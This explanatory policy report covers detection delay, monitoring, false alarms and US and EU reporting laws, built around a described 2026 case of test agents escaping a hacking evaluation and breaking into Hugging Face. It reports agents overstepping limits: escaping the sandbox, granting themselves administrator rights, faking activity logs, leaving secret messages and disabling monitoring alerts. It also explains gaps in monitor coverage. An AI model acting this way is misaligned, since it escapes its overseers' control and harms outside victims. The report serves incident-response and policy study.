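# Detecting AI security incidents in time for reporting duties and emergency halts

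## What has to happen between an incident and a report or a halt

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that lets a model pursue a task over many steps by running commands and using software tools. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment, and they had found a way out of it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and published a notice about it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not connect the break-in with its own agents until July 20, nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended. Sources told Reuters (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*) that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI told it who the intruder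 was.

The delay matters because some laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time. California's SB 53, for example, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the summary in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026). Companies and governments may also want to order a halt, which means stopping a model's use, testing or training. Someone has to notice the incident before it can be reported or lead to a halt.

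Security specialists call the time an intruder goes unnoticed dwell time. The equivalent for AI incidents is detection delay, the time from the start of an incident until someone able to act understands what is happening. Its length depends on when the incident is considered to have started. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet through a flaw in an internal service on May 26. If that escape counts as part of the same incident, the delay was almost eight weeks instead of nine days. Sidhu and colleagues list when an AI incident begins and ends among the field's open problems.

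### Three kinds of incident

The term AI security incident covers serious misuse of an AI system by people, break-ins by outsiders, and unauthorized actions by the system itself.

Anna Pham, the founder of Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, found a clear case of misuse during a routine check of an online threat database. A suspicious server held a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash with its safety restrictions disabled. Știrile ProTV, in *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, relays her account from the British outlet Metro. An unknown Chinese-speaking operator had used the model against a European telecommunications provider and 13 affiliated companies, and had gained access to millions of patient records. The agent never refused a request in more than 70 sessions over more than two weeks. The operator mostly checked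 on progress and set the next goal, sometimes in two words. Pham said the agent had not gone rogue, since it did what its operator wanted.

A developer can also be the victim. For example, a criminal might log in to a developer's network with an employee's password and copy the weights of its best model, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. SB 53 counts unauthorized access to model weights, or their removal, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury.

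Sometimes there is no attacker, and the model itself goes beyond what its developer has authorized. In a small example OpenAI gives from training, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its machine, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Nobody was harmed, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI counts this tendency to use unintended tools among the causes of the Hugging Face break-in.

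One event can belong to two of these kinds, depending on whose view one takes. In the July incident, OpenAI was dealing with models that had exceeded their authorization, while Hugging Face was dealing with an unknown outsider in its servers. The distinction is still useful for detection because each kind leaves traces in different places. Misuse shows up in what people ask a model to do, and a model's own misconduct shows up in its commands and, often, its written reasoning. Someone who copies the weights may never open a session with the model, so a developer that monitors only its models' sessions would miss the theft.

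### From event to halt

Before an incident can lead to a report or a halt, it has to leave a signal, which is any recorded trace of it, whether or not anyone looks. Recognition happens when someone able to act understands that the signal indicates an incident. Attribution means establishing which model, account or organization caused it. A report to the authorities and a halt can then follow. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

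OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before it recognized an incident. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several such signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on it are separate failures that need different remedies. More sensors would have done little about the June 27 alert, because staff had already investigated it and found the right source but did not see it as a reason to intervene.

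Hugging Face had the opposite difficulty. It recognized the incident within days but could not attribute it. Its *Security incident disclosure* of July 16, 2026 describes an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system". But the company did not know which language model powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. It also did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The difference matters to investigators because the provider of a hosted model may have a record of the whole attack, whereas an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine need not leave a record with anyone else.

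By July 19, OpenAI knew that one of its evaluations was behind strange activity on its own network, but it had no sign of a link to Hugging Face. Two days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face knew about the damage but not who had caused it. The companies connected the evaluation to the break-in only when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored and got in touch to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

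These steps do not always happen in the same order. Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation before it knew of an outside victim. But a victim can only secure its own systems. To stop a hosted model, someone has to identify the organization running it, or that organization has to notice the problem itself.

An incident may go unreported even when it is fully understood. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already occurred, which leaves out near misses. A halt can also fail for practical reasons. After July, OpenAI announced repairs that include a tool for finding and stopping evaluations across the whole company by type of task or agent, so that responders can end them "quickly and conclusively".

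### Transcripts, telemetry and monitors

Investigators work mainly from transcripts and telemetry. A transcript records one model session, including its inputs, its outputs, the tools the model used and any reasoning it wrote down. Telemetry consists of the records machines keep as they run, covering logins, network connections, permission changes and cloud account activity. Transcripts are better evidence of what a model was trying to do because they can contain remarks that a network log would not. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces a passage in which an agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized".

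Telemetry is useful because it records effects no matter who causes them, and it was the evidence Hugging Face had. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company used language models to sort its security telemetry and found the compromise when the system correlated unusual signals. Hugging Face then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

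People cannot read this much material unaided. Reuters' sources said OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, so quickly that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. (OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.) Developers therefore rely on monitors, automated systems that read transcripts or telemetry and raise alerts. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

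Monitors work at different speeds. In the setup Sidhu and colleagues describe, fast classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs during use, and slower, more thorough classifiers then examine whatever the fast ones flag. Other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs for failures that a quick check cannot catch. Only live monitoring can interrupt an incident, and it has to produce a result before the session is complete.

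Retrospective review means searching stored transcripts or telemetry for incidents that nobody caught at the time. It comes too late to prevent those incidents, but investigators can repeat it whenever they learn what to look for. After July, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to detect the behaviour it had just discovered and ran them over millions of past sessions. This kind of search revealed the agent that changed the time on its post. Retrospective review is possible only if the developer has kept the records.

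People also catch incidents that automated detection misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of the cases. The study covered production incidents in general, so the figure is at best a rough guide to security incidents.

A monitor's coverage is separate from its accuracy. Coverage is the share of a developer's model activity, including internal use, that the monitor checks. Before July, OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. It had no such monitors on the evaluations from which the agents escaped.

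### Who can see what

The developer of a hosted model has the fullest view. It can store transcripts from its staff and all its customers, along with its network telemetry. It mostly can't see beyond its own network, so it may see an agent send a command to another company's server but not what the command did there. If someone runs a copy of an open-weight model on their own hardware, as the operator in Pham's case may have done, the developer sees nothing.

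A business customer that builds a product on a developer's model can see its own users' sessions and the effects on its own systems, but not whether many of the developer's other customers had the same odd request that week. Sidhu and colleagues note that the business may also lack access to some of the context its users supply.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which much of this runs. They have telemetry about accounts, machines and traffic, but largely leave what happens inside a customer's rented space to the customer. During the July break-in, OpenAI's agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal could confirm that its own platform was intact, but the problem was in the customer's application.

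Victims see the damage, possibly before anyone else does. They have good reason to investigate but, as Hugging Face found, little means of finding out who or what is behind the intrusion. Outside researchers have even less evidence unless a developer gives them access. In September 2026, a week after Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test, volunteers were finding more websites where agents had gathered. Axios, in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), could describe the agents on the wiki only as "believed to be OpenAI's". Anyone could read the messages, but the developer normally holds the records that would establish whose agents wrote them.

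Governments seldom hold these records. They learn of incidents from company reports, victims who call the police, the press, and investigations in which they can demand answers.

### Why testing and training are harder to watch

A model in testing may lack a public product's filters and have no customers to complain. Testers have to remove safeguards to measure the most a model can do, so OpenAI ran its hacking evaluation without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. It also left out the products' standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions. When OpenAI restored ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software in later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions the company checked.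 These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, which already knew what had gone wrong when it obtained them.

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, makes the broader complaint that companies leave most internal use of their models unmonitored, an inference drawn from public materials. The essay compares an AI company to a laboratory that works with pathogens, rather than to a carmaker that can test a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering anyone outside, because a model that staff use to write security code could help itself escape. It asks companies to at least log all internal use of their most advanced models and search the logs afterwards, and preferably to have live controls that can intervene. OpenAI's figures for its coding agents show better coverage than the essay inferred, but they also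 show that a company can monitor most of its internal use and still miss the part that matters. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation where a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, has access to tools.

Outsiders normally see this work only if something escapes. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The number comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the coverage does not explain what counts as a loss of control. If the number is roughly right, most of these events became known only because an attorney general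 asked about them.

Even investigators invited by a developer see only part of the evidence. The research organization METR examined the July incident with OpenAI's cooperation, concentrating on July 7 to 13 (METR, 2026). Its remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. In the week of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive access based on need, including to unfinished versions of models, training data and the monitoring systems. METR is to assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Apollo Research, another of the four, will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model that was covertly working against its developer.

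## The arithmetic of detection delay and false alarms

### How long a halt can take

A halt prevents harm only if it takes effect before the harm occurs. Once there is a signal, staff have to sort it from the false alarms, which is called triage, someone with authority has to decide what to do, and engineers have to shut the system down. The condition for success is:

time to signal + triage + decision + shutdown < time to serious harm

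The security writer Winn Schwartau expresses the same idea with the formula P > D + R, where P is how long a protective barrier delays an attacker, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. In his example, a jewellery shop has an ordinary glass window that doesn't delay robbers. The alarm takes a second to go off and the robbers expect the police two minutes later, so they have 121 seconds to work.

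In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in about 13 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor had raised an alert one hour into the spread, the alert had waited four hours for triage, managers had taken two hours to decide, and engineers had needed half an hour to stop the run. The halt would have come after 7.5 hours and cut the spread short. If the alert had waited ten hours for triage, the halt would have come after 13.5 hours, which is too late. A faster monitor would hardly have helped, because it could have saved at most one hour.

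The same sum can be done backwards to find the latest useful alarm. A physical security training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States assumes a response time of 100 seconds and adds up an intruder's steps in reverse order, beginning with 10 seconds to get out over the fence and 30 seconds to cross the ground in front of it. The step at which the total reaches 100 seconds is the critical detection point, and guards will arrive too late if the alarm comes after it. In the first version of the July example, triage, decision and shutdown take six and a half hours, so the last useful signal would have come six and a half hours into the spread.

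Some harm builds up over time. An intruder reading patient records does more damage every hour, so even a late halt limits the harm. An article in Times Higher Education on Schwartau's approach therefore measures risk as exposure time, or how long an intruder can do damage without interference. The theft of a model's weights is different, because once the thief has a complete copy, shutting down the developer's service does not recover it.

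A report stays useful for longer than a halt. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme describe how an authority can use a report to warn other firms about a threat that is still spreading and advise them on preventing and detecting such attacks. If an agent got in through a flaw in widely used software, a report that arrives after the first victim has lost its data may still protect the second. A developer can also use a late finding to determine whether a blackmailer who claims to have its weights is bluffing.

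Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, cites emergency responses in other dangerous industries. The US aviation authority closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, and Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl 36 hours after the accident began. Both measures came too late for the first victims but were meant to protect others. Learning from an incident takes far longer. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the US nuclear regulator started a research programme that led to new fire-safety rules in 1980. Whether the first report took an hour or a week would have mattered little for that learning.

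Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, could have fairly relaxed reporting deadlines. They would accept a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would distract staff from containing the problem. Relaxed deadlines work better for learning from incidents than for warning other possible victims, who need to hear about an attack while it is still going on.

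### Why most alerts are false

Triage can take up much of the available time because even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when incidents are rare. Two figures usually describe a monitor's accuracy. Recall is the share of real incidents that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. Neither figure tells the person reading an alert how likely it is to be real. That likelihood is the monitor's precision, and it also depends on how common incidents are. If p is the share of sessions that contain an incident, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

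precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

An imaginary developer has one million sessions a day, 10 of which each contain a separate real incident. Its monitor has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. On an average day, it flags 9.5 incidents and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are real. If a person needs 30 minutes to check each alert, checking a day's alerts takes about 505 hours, or the full working day of 63 people.

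Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about ordinary computer networks. He imagined a small installation that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. He called his starting probabilities subjective and wanted researchers to measure them, but the conclusion holds for any event that is rare enough.

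The table below compares different monitoring setups for the imaginary developer. The last two rows add a second monitor that rereads whatever the first one flags and keeps 90 percent of the real incidents. All the figures are illustrative.

| Monitoring | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, as described | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 505 |
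| The same, with perfect recall | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 505 |
| The same, with a false-positive rate of 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 10 |
| Second monitor clears 98% of false alerts | 8.6 | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| Second monitor clears 50% of false alerts | 8.6 | 500 | 1.7% | 254 |

Lowering the false-positive rate greatly reduces the workload, whereas even perfect recall would barely change it. Adding a second monitor is a practical way to lower that rate. The second monitor has to read only about 1,000 sessions a day instead of a million, so the developer can use a slower and more thorough one, as in the layered arrangement that Sidhu and colleagues describe.

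Adding the second monitor also increases the number of missed incidents, because it can't recover anything the first one missed and it wrongly dismisses some of the real incidents the first one caught. In the example, the developer goes from missing one incident every two days to missing about three. The benefit also depends on how well the second monitor handles difficult cases. The harmless sessions that reach it are the ones that already looked suspicious, such as those of a security engineer testing the company's own defences, and a monitor that rarely makes mistakes on ordinary sessions may make many on these. Researchers have measured error rates for real monitors, but a rate measured on typical sessions can't be assumed to hold at the second stage.

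False alerts also delay the response to real ones. If the imaginary developer's staff can check 500 alerts a day and 1,010 arrive, the backlog grows by 510 a day. After a week, the backlog is about 3,600 alerts, and if staff take them in order, a new alert waits about a week to be read. Sorting alerts by severity helps with incidents that look serious from the start. According to Sidhu and colleagues, how to balance a monitor's sensitivity against the fatigue of the people who read its alerts remains an open problem.

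Responding to every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals. Waiting can improve precision if more evidence arrives in the meantime, such as a second alert from the same account. But the wait counts towards the timing condition, and a developer that always waits for a second alert won't respond to an incident that produces only one.

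### Checking a sample

A developer that can't afford to run its best monitor on every session may run it on a random sample. Suppose it checks a share s of sessions, the monitor has recall r, and an incident consists of n sessions. The chance of catching any one of those sessions is s × r, so the chance of missing it is 1 − sr. If the sessions are independent of one another, the chance of catching at least one is:

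1 − (1 − sr)^n

With a sample of 1 percent of sessions and a recall of 0.9, the developer has a 0.9 percent chance of catching an incident confined to one session. If the incident spans 100 sessions, the chance rises to about 60 percent, and with a 5 percent sample it rises to 99 percent. Sampling can therefore catch large, repetitive incidents, but it rarely catches a single session that does serious damage.

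These figures are lower when detection must come early enough for a halt to help. If only the first 40 of the 100 sessions take place early enough, a 1 percent sample has about a 30 percent chance of catching the incident in time. Detecting one of the later sessions may still lead to a report.

The formula also assumes that each session gives the monitor an independent chance to catch the incident, which may not be true. Suppose a recall of 0.9 means that the monitor always recognizes nine out of ten equally common kinds of incident and never recognizes the tenth. With a 1 percent sample, the chance of catching a 100-session incident falls only from the formula's 60 percent to 57 percent. But if the developer checks every session, it falls from near certainty to 90 percent, because the monitor misses every session of the tenth kind.

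The way a developer draws its sample can cause a similar problem. If it picks 1 percent of its accounts and reads everything they do, it has about a 1 percent chance of catching an incident that comes from one account, however many sessions that account runs. If it leaves out a category of work, as OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring left out the evaluations from which its agents escaped, then s is zero for that category and the sample can't catch an incident there, however large.

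Once a reviewer confirms one bad session, the developer can also retrieve every other session from the same account or test run, including those outside the original sample.

### The incentive not to look

Monitoring costs money, and a developer may see little benefit in finding incidents that it then has to report. If the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer discovers an incident, the developer doesn't have to report incidents it never discovers.

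*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this problem for consumer products. A firm can pay to find out how much harm its product is likely to cause, and does so if the information is worth more to it than it costs. When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Customers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad results or never investigated, so silence does only limited damage to sales. When disclosure is mandatory, firms must publish bad results too, which makes investigating less valuable to them, so fewer do it. Either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra openness outweighs the lost research.

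The incentive not to look may be stronger for AI incidents than for product tests. A manufacturer can use good test results to sell more, whereas a developer that searches its logs and finds nothing has little to advertise. But developers also have reasons to look for some incidents. A numerical example in Laube and Böhme assumes that an undetected breach costs a firm 25 times as much as one it detects and reports, because the intruder has time to take over much of its network. Something similar may be true when an intruder is trying to steal a developer's model weights. When a customer uses a model to attack strangers, the strangers suffer most of the damage, so the developer has less to lose by not knowing.

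One remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but doubt that regulators know enough to do so. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. A monitoring rule for AI could similarly cover public products but not internal tests.

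Arnold and Llerena nevertheless consider minimum requirements necessary. If a reporting duty applies only to what a company finds in a risk assessment, and no rule says how thorough the assessment must be, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it badly. Ortega's proposal leaves this gap open, since it gives providers 24 hours from discovery but does not say how actively they should look for incidents. He also defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the safety case a provider writes before releasing a model, and he admits that this encourages providers to make as few claims as possible. He suggests that a government body could review safety cases before release to make sure they include the basic claims.

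A law could instead start the clock when the developer should have known about the incident, or punish it for incidents that it ought to have found. Laube and Böhme model something close to this. In their model, auditors find every unreported breach but can't tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it, so the firm pays the penalty in both cases. Under such a rule, a higher penalty makes firms spend more on detection. But in the numerical example, firms that face a low penalty spend far less on detection than they would with no reporting duty, and put the money into prevention instead. Under both the low and the high penalty, firms still spend more on detection and less on prevention than would be best for all of them together. These results depend on auditors never missing a breach, and Laube and Böhme warn that empirical evidence is lacking for the effect of information sharing on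 firms' security controls.

False alarms make a "should have known" standard hard to apply. If a developer's records show that the right alert arrived on Tuesday along with 1,000 others, a court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have read it by Wednesday. Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, avoids that question. In Polinsky and Shavell's model it also makes the two disclosure rules equivalent, because customers who are sure of compensation no longer need to know the risk. Strict liability would give a developer less reason to stay ignorant of harm, since the developer would have to pay for it anyway, but it would do little about near misses.

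Another approach is to make reporting less risky for the developer. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on losses of control that the state says the company had admitted, and other developers may conclude that not counting theirs is safer. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies anonymize their reports and combine them with others, so that regulators learn about problems without punishing the companies that looked for them. Anonymous reports would work for studying a common flaw, but a victim in Hugging Face's position also needs to know whose agents are in its servers.

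## What the reporting laws count from and what they require to be watched

California, New York and Illinois each require developers of frontier AI models to report serious incidents. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The three laws define an incident in the same words but count the reporting deadline from different moments. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

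### When the clock starts

SB 53 (reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack) gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law doesn't define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it is sure the event meets the legal definition. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) similarly describes the law as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely happened.

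New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted the same rule for her state's RAISE Act, but legislators secured a shorter deadline and a lower standard of certainty. According to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois's SB 315, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. Developers in both states therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

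Someone at the company still has to learn the facts. An alert that nobody reads probably doesn't start the clock. OpenAI's alert of June 27 would be a harder case, because on-call staff investigated it. A court would have to decide whether what they knew supported a reasonable belief, and whether their knowledge counted as the company's.

If the July break-in at Hugging Face had qualified as a critical safety incident and all three laws had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4 in California and on July 23 in the other two states, because OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20. Those deadlines fall 24 and 12 days after the break-in began, and both counts include nine days of detection delay. Counted from the agents' first escape on May 26, the reports would have been due after 70 and 58 days, so a shorter reporting deadline makes little difference when detection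 takes that long.

All three states also require a developer that discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. But this duty applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents, and most of those involve harm that has already happened. If a group stole a model's weights to prepare an attack, the theft alone would not trigger the 24-hour deadline.

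A report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a plain description. The official forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The laws don't require the developer to say when or how it found the incident, although Arnold and Llerena list the time between breach and detection among the main things the public needs to know about the July break-in.

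If a developer met its reporting deadline, a regulator could use the filing date to estimate how long the developer took to discover the incident. Under California's 15-day deadline, a report filed 40 days after an incident would mean that discovery took between 25 and 40 days. Under a 72-hour deadline, the range would be 37 to 40 days, so a shorter deadline makes the estimate more precise.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The article covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days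 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, adds deadlines of two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code counts from when the company becomes aware that its model played a part, which in the July case would have been July 20. However, the EU rules probably do not cover such a test, since the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

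Reporting deadlines can start earlier under ordinary cybersecurity law. NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive for important services and infrastructure, requires a company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. These deadlines apply even if the company doesn't know who attacked it. Under such a rule, a victim in Hugging Face's position could send a warning days before a developer in OpenAI's position knew that it had anything to report.

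| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | What starts the clock | Required content | Duty to monitor or keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Developer discovers the incident | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | No specific standard |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts supporting a reasonable belief | Same as California | Large developers must publish how they identify incidents |
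| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Developer learns facts supporting a reasonable belief | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | Same as New York from 2028, with a yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware | Initial report may be incomplete | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; monitoring during use |
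| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents; the Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code | In the Code, company becomes aware of its model's involvement | In the Code, dates, harm, chain of events, model and response, with a later analysis of causes | Track and document incidents; the Code adds a search of outside sources |
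| NIS2 | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a notification; final report one month later | Company becomes aware | Suspected malice first, then severity and impact, then cause | Security measures must include incident detection; detailed logging rules for cloud providers and some others |

### Whether the July break-in counted

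The three states recognize four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

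In the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

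Nobody was hurt in the July break-in, so Arnold and Llerena conclude that only the category for deceptive models could apply. They doubt that the incident met every condition.

In July, it was unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that METR's investigation found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception more plausible, but to qualify, the deception must also target the developer and serve to subvert its controls or monitoring. A log faked to fool the test's scoring system might not qualify. The escape itself might not qualify either, because an agent can use a software flaw to get past a barrier without deceiving anyone.

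The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, so the condition about evaluations is easier to meet than some coverage suggests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack the targets it had set them, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena agree that this condition was arguably met.

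They consider catastrophic risk the hardest condition. The break-in did limited financial damage, and most improvements in AI models increase what an agent could do, so greater hacking ability alone doesn't distinguish an incident. But the legal definition of catastrophic risk requires only a risk of mass harm, and it includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, both of which happened in July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls. A regulator could cite those words. However, the law doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so a developer that already considered its model dangerous could reply that the incident only confirmed what it knew.

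The case for reporting is therefore stronger than it was in July, though still uncertain. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings about two weeks later.

A later event may fit the definition better. According to the state's lawsuit, as relayed in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could turn off monitoring and block the alerts it raised. That is close to the law's wording on subverting monitoring, and the agents were in use at the company, not in a test. A regulator would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

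Arnold and Llerena object to the whole approach because a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what an incident implies about future risk, until it has investigated. They argue that reports are supposed to produce that information, so a law shouldn't require the developer to have it before the duty to report applies.

New York first passed a broader definition. In the Counsel Stack copy of the original RAISE Act, it covers a model autonomously doing something its user hadn't requested, the theft or escape of model weights, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. None of these required an injury, but the event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The July break-in fits at least two of these descriptions. The legislature repealed that text through an amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible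 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which uses California's definition instead.

### The case for a narrow trigger

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office has to review every report that developers submit, and a broad trigger could make an urgent one hard to spot among many that need no response. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a rule covering every loss of control would have produced more than 80 reports from one company. Those reports would have involved little paperwork, since each needs only a few sentences. A rule that also covered every blocked attempt would create much more.

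Another objection to a wider trigger is cost. Arnold and Llerena would keep narrow triggers for detailed reports, but they think a short notice is cheap enough to justify a wider one. A simpler trigger might also save money, because the company could file without first having lawyers decide whether a model had been deceptive.

Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to revise the reporting triggers, partly because a kind of event that is alarming the first time may no longer be informative once developers understand it. They would also use periodic reports for events that need no quick response.

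Companies also worry about confidentiality, because an incident report can reveal trade secrets and weaknesses that another attacker could use. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws but allow officials to pass them to other parts of government. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules so that companies will share more. They also want governments to warn other companies that might be vulnerable, which is harder if the details stay inside one state agency.

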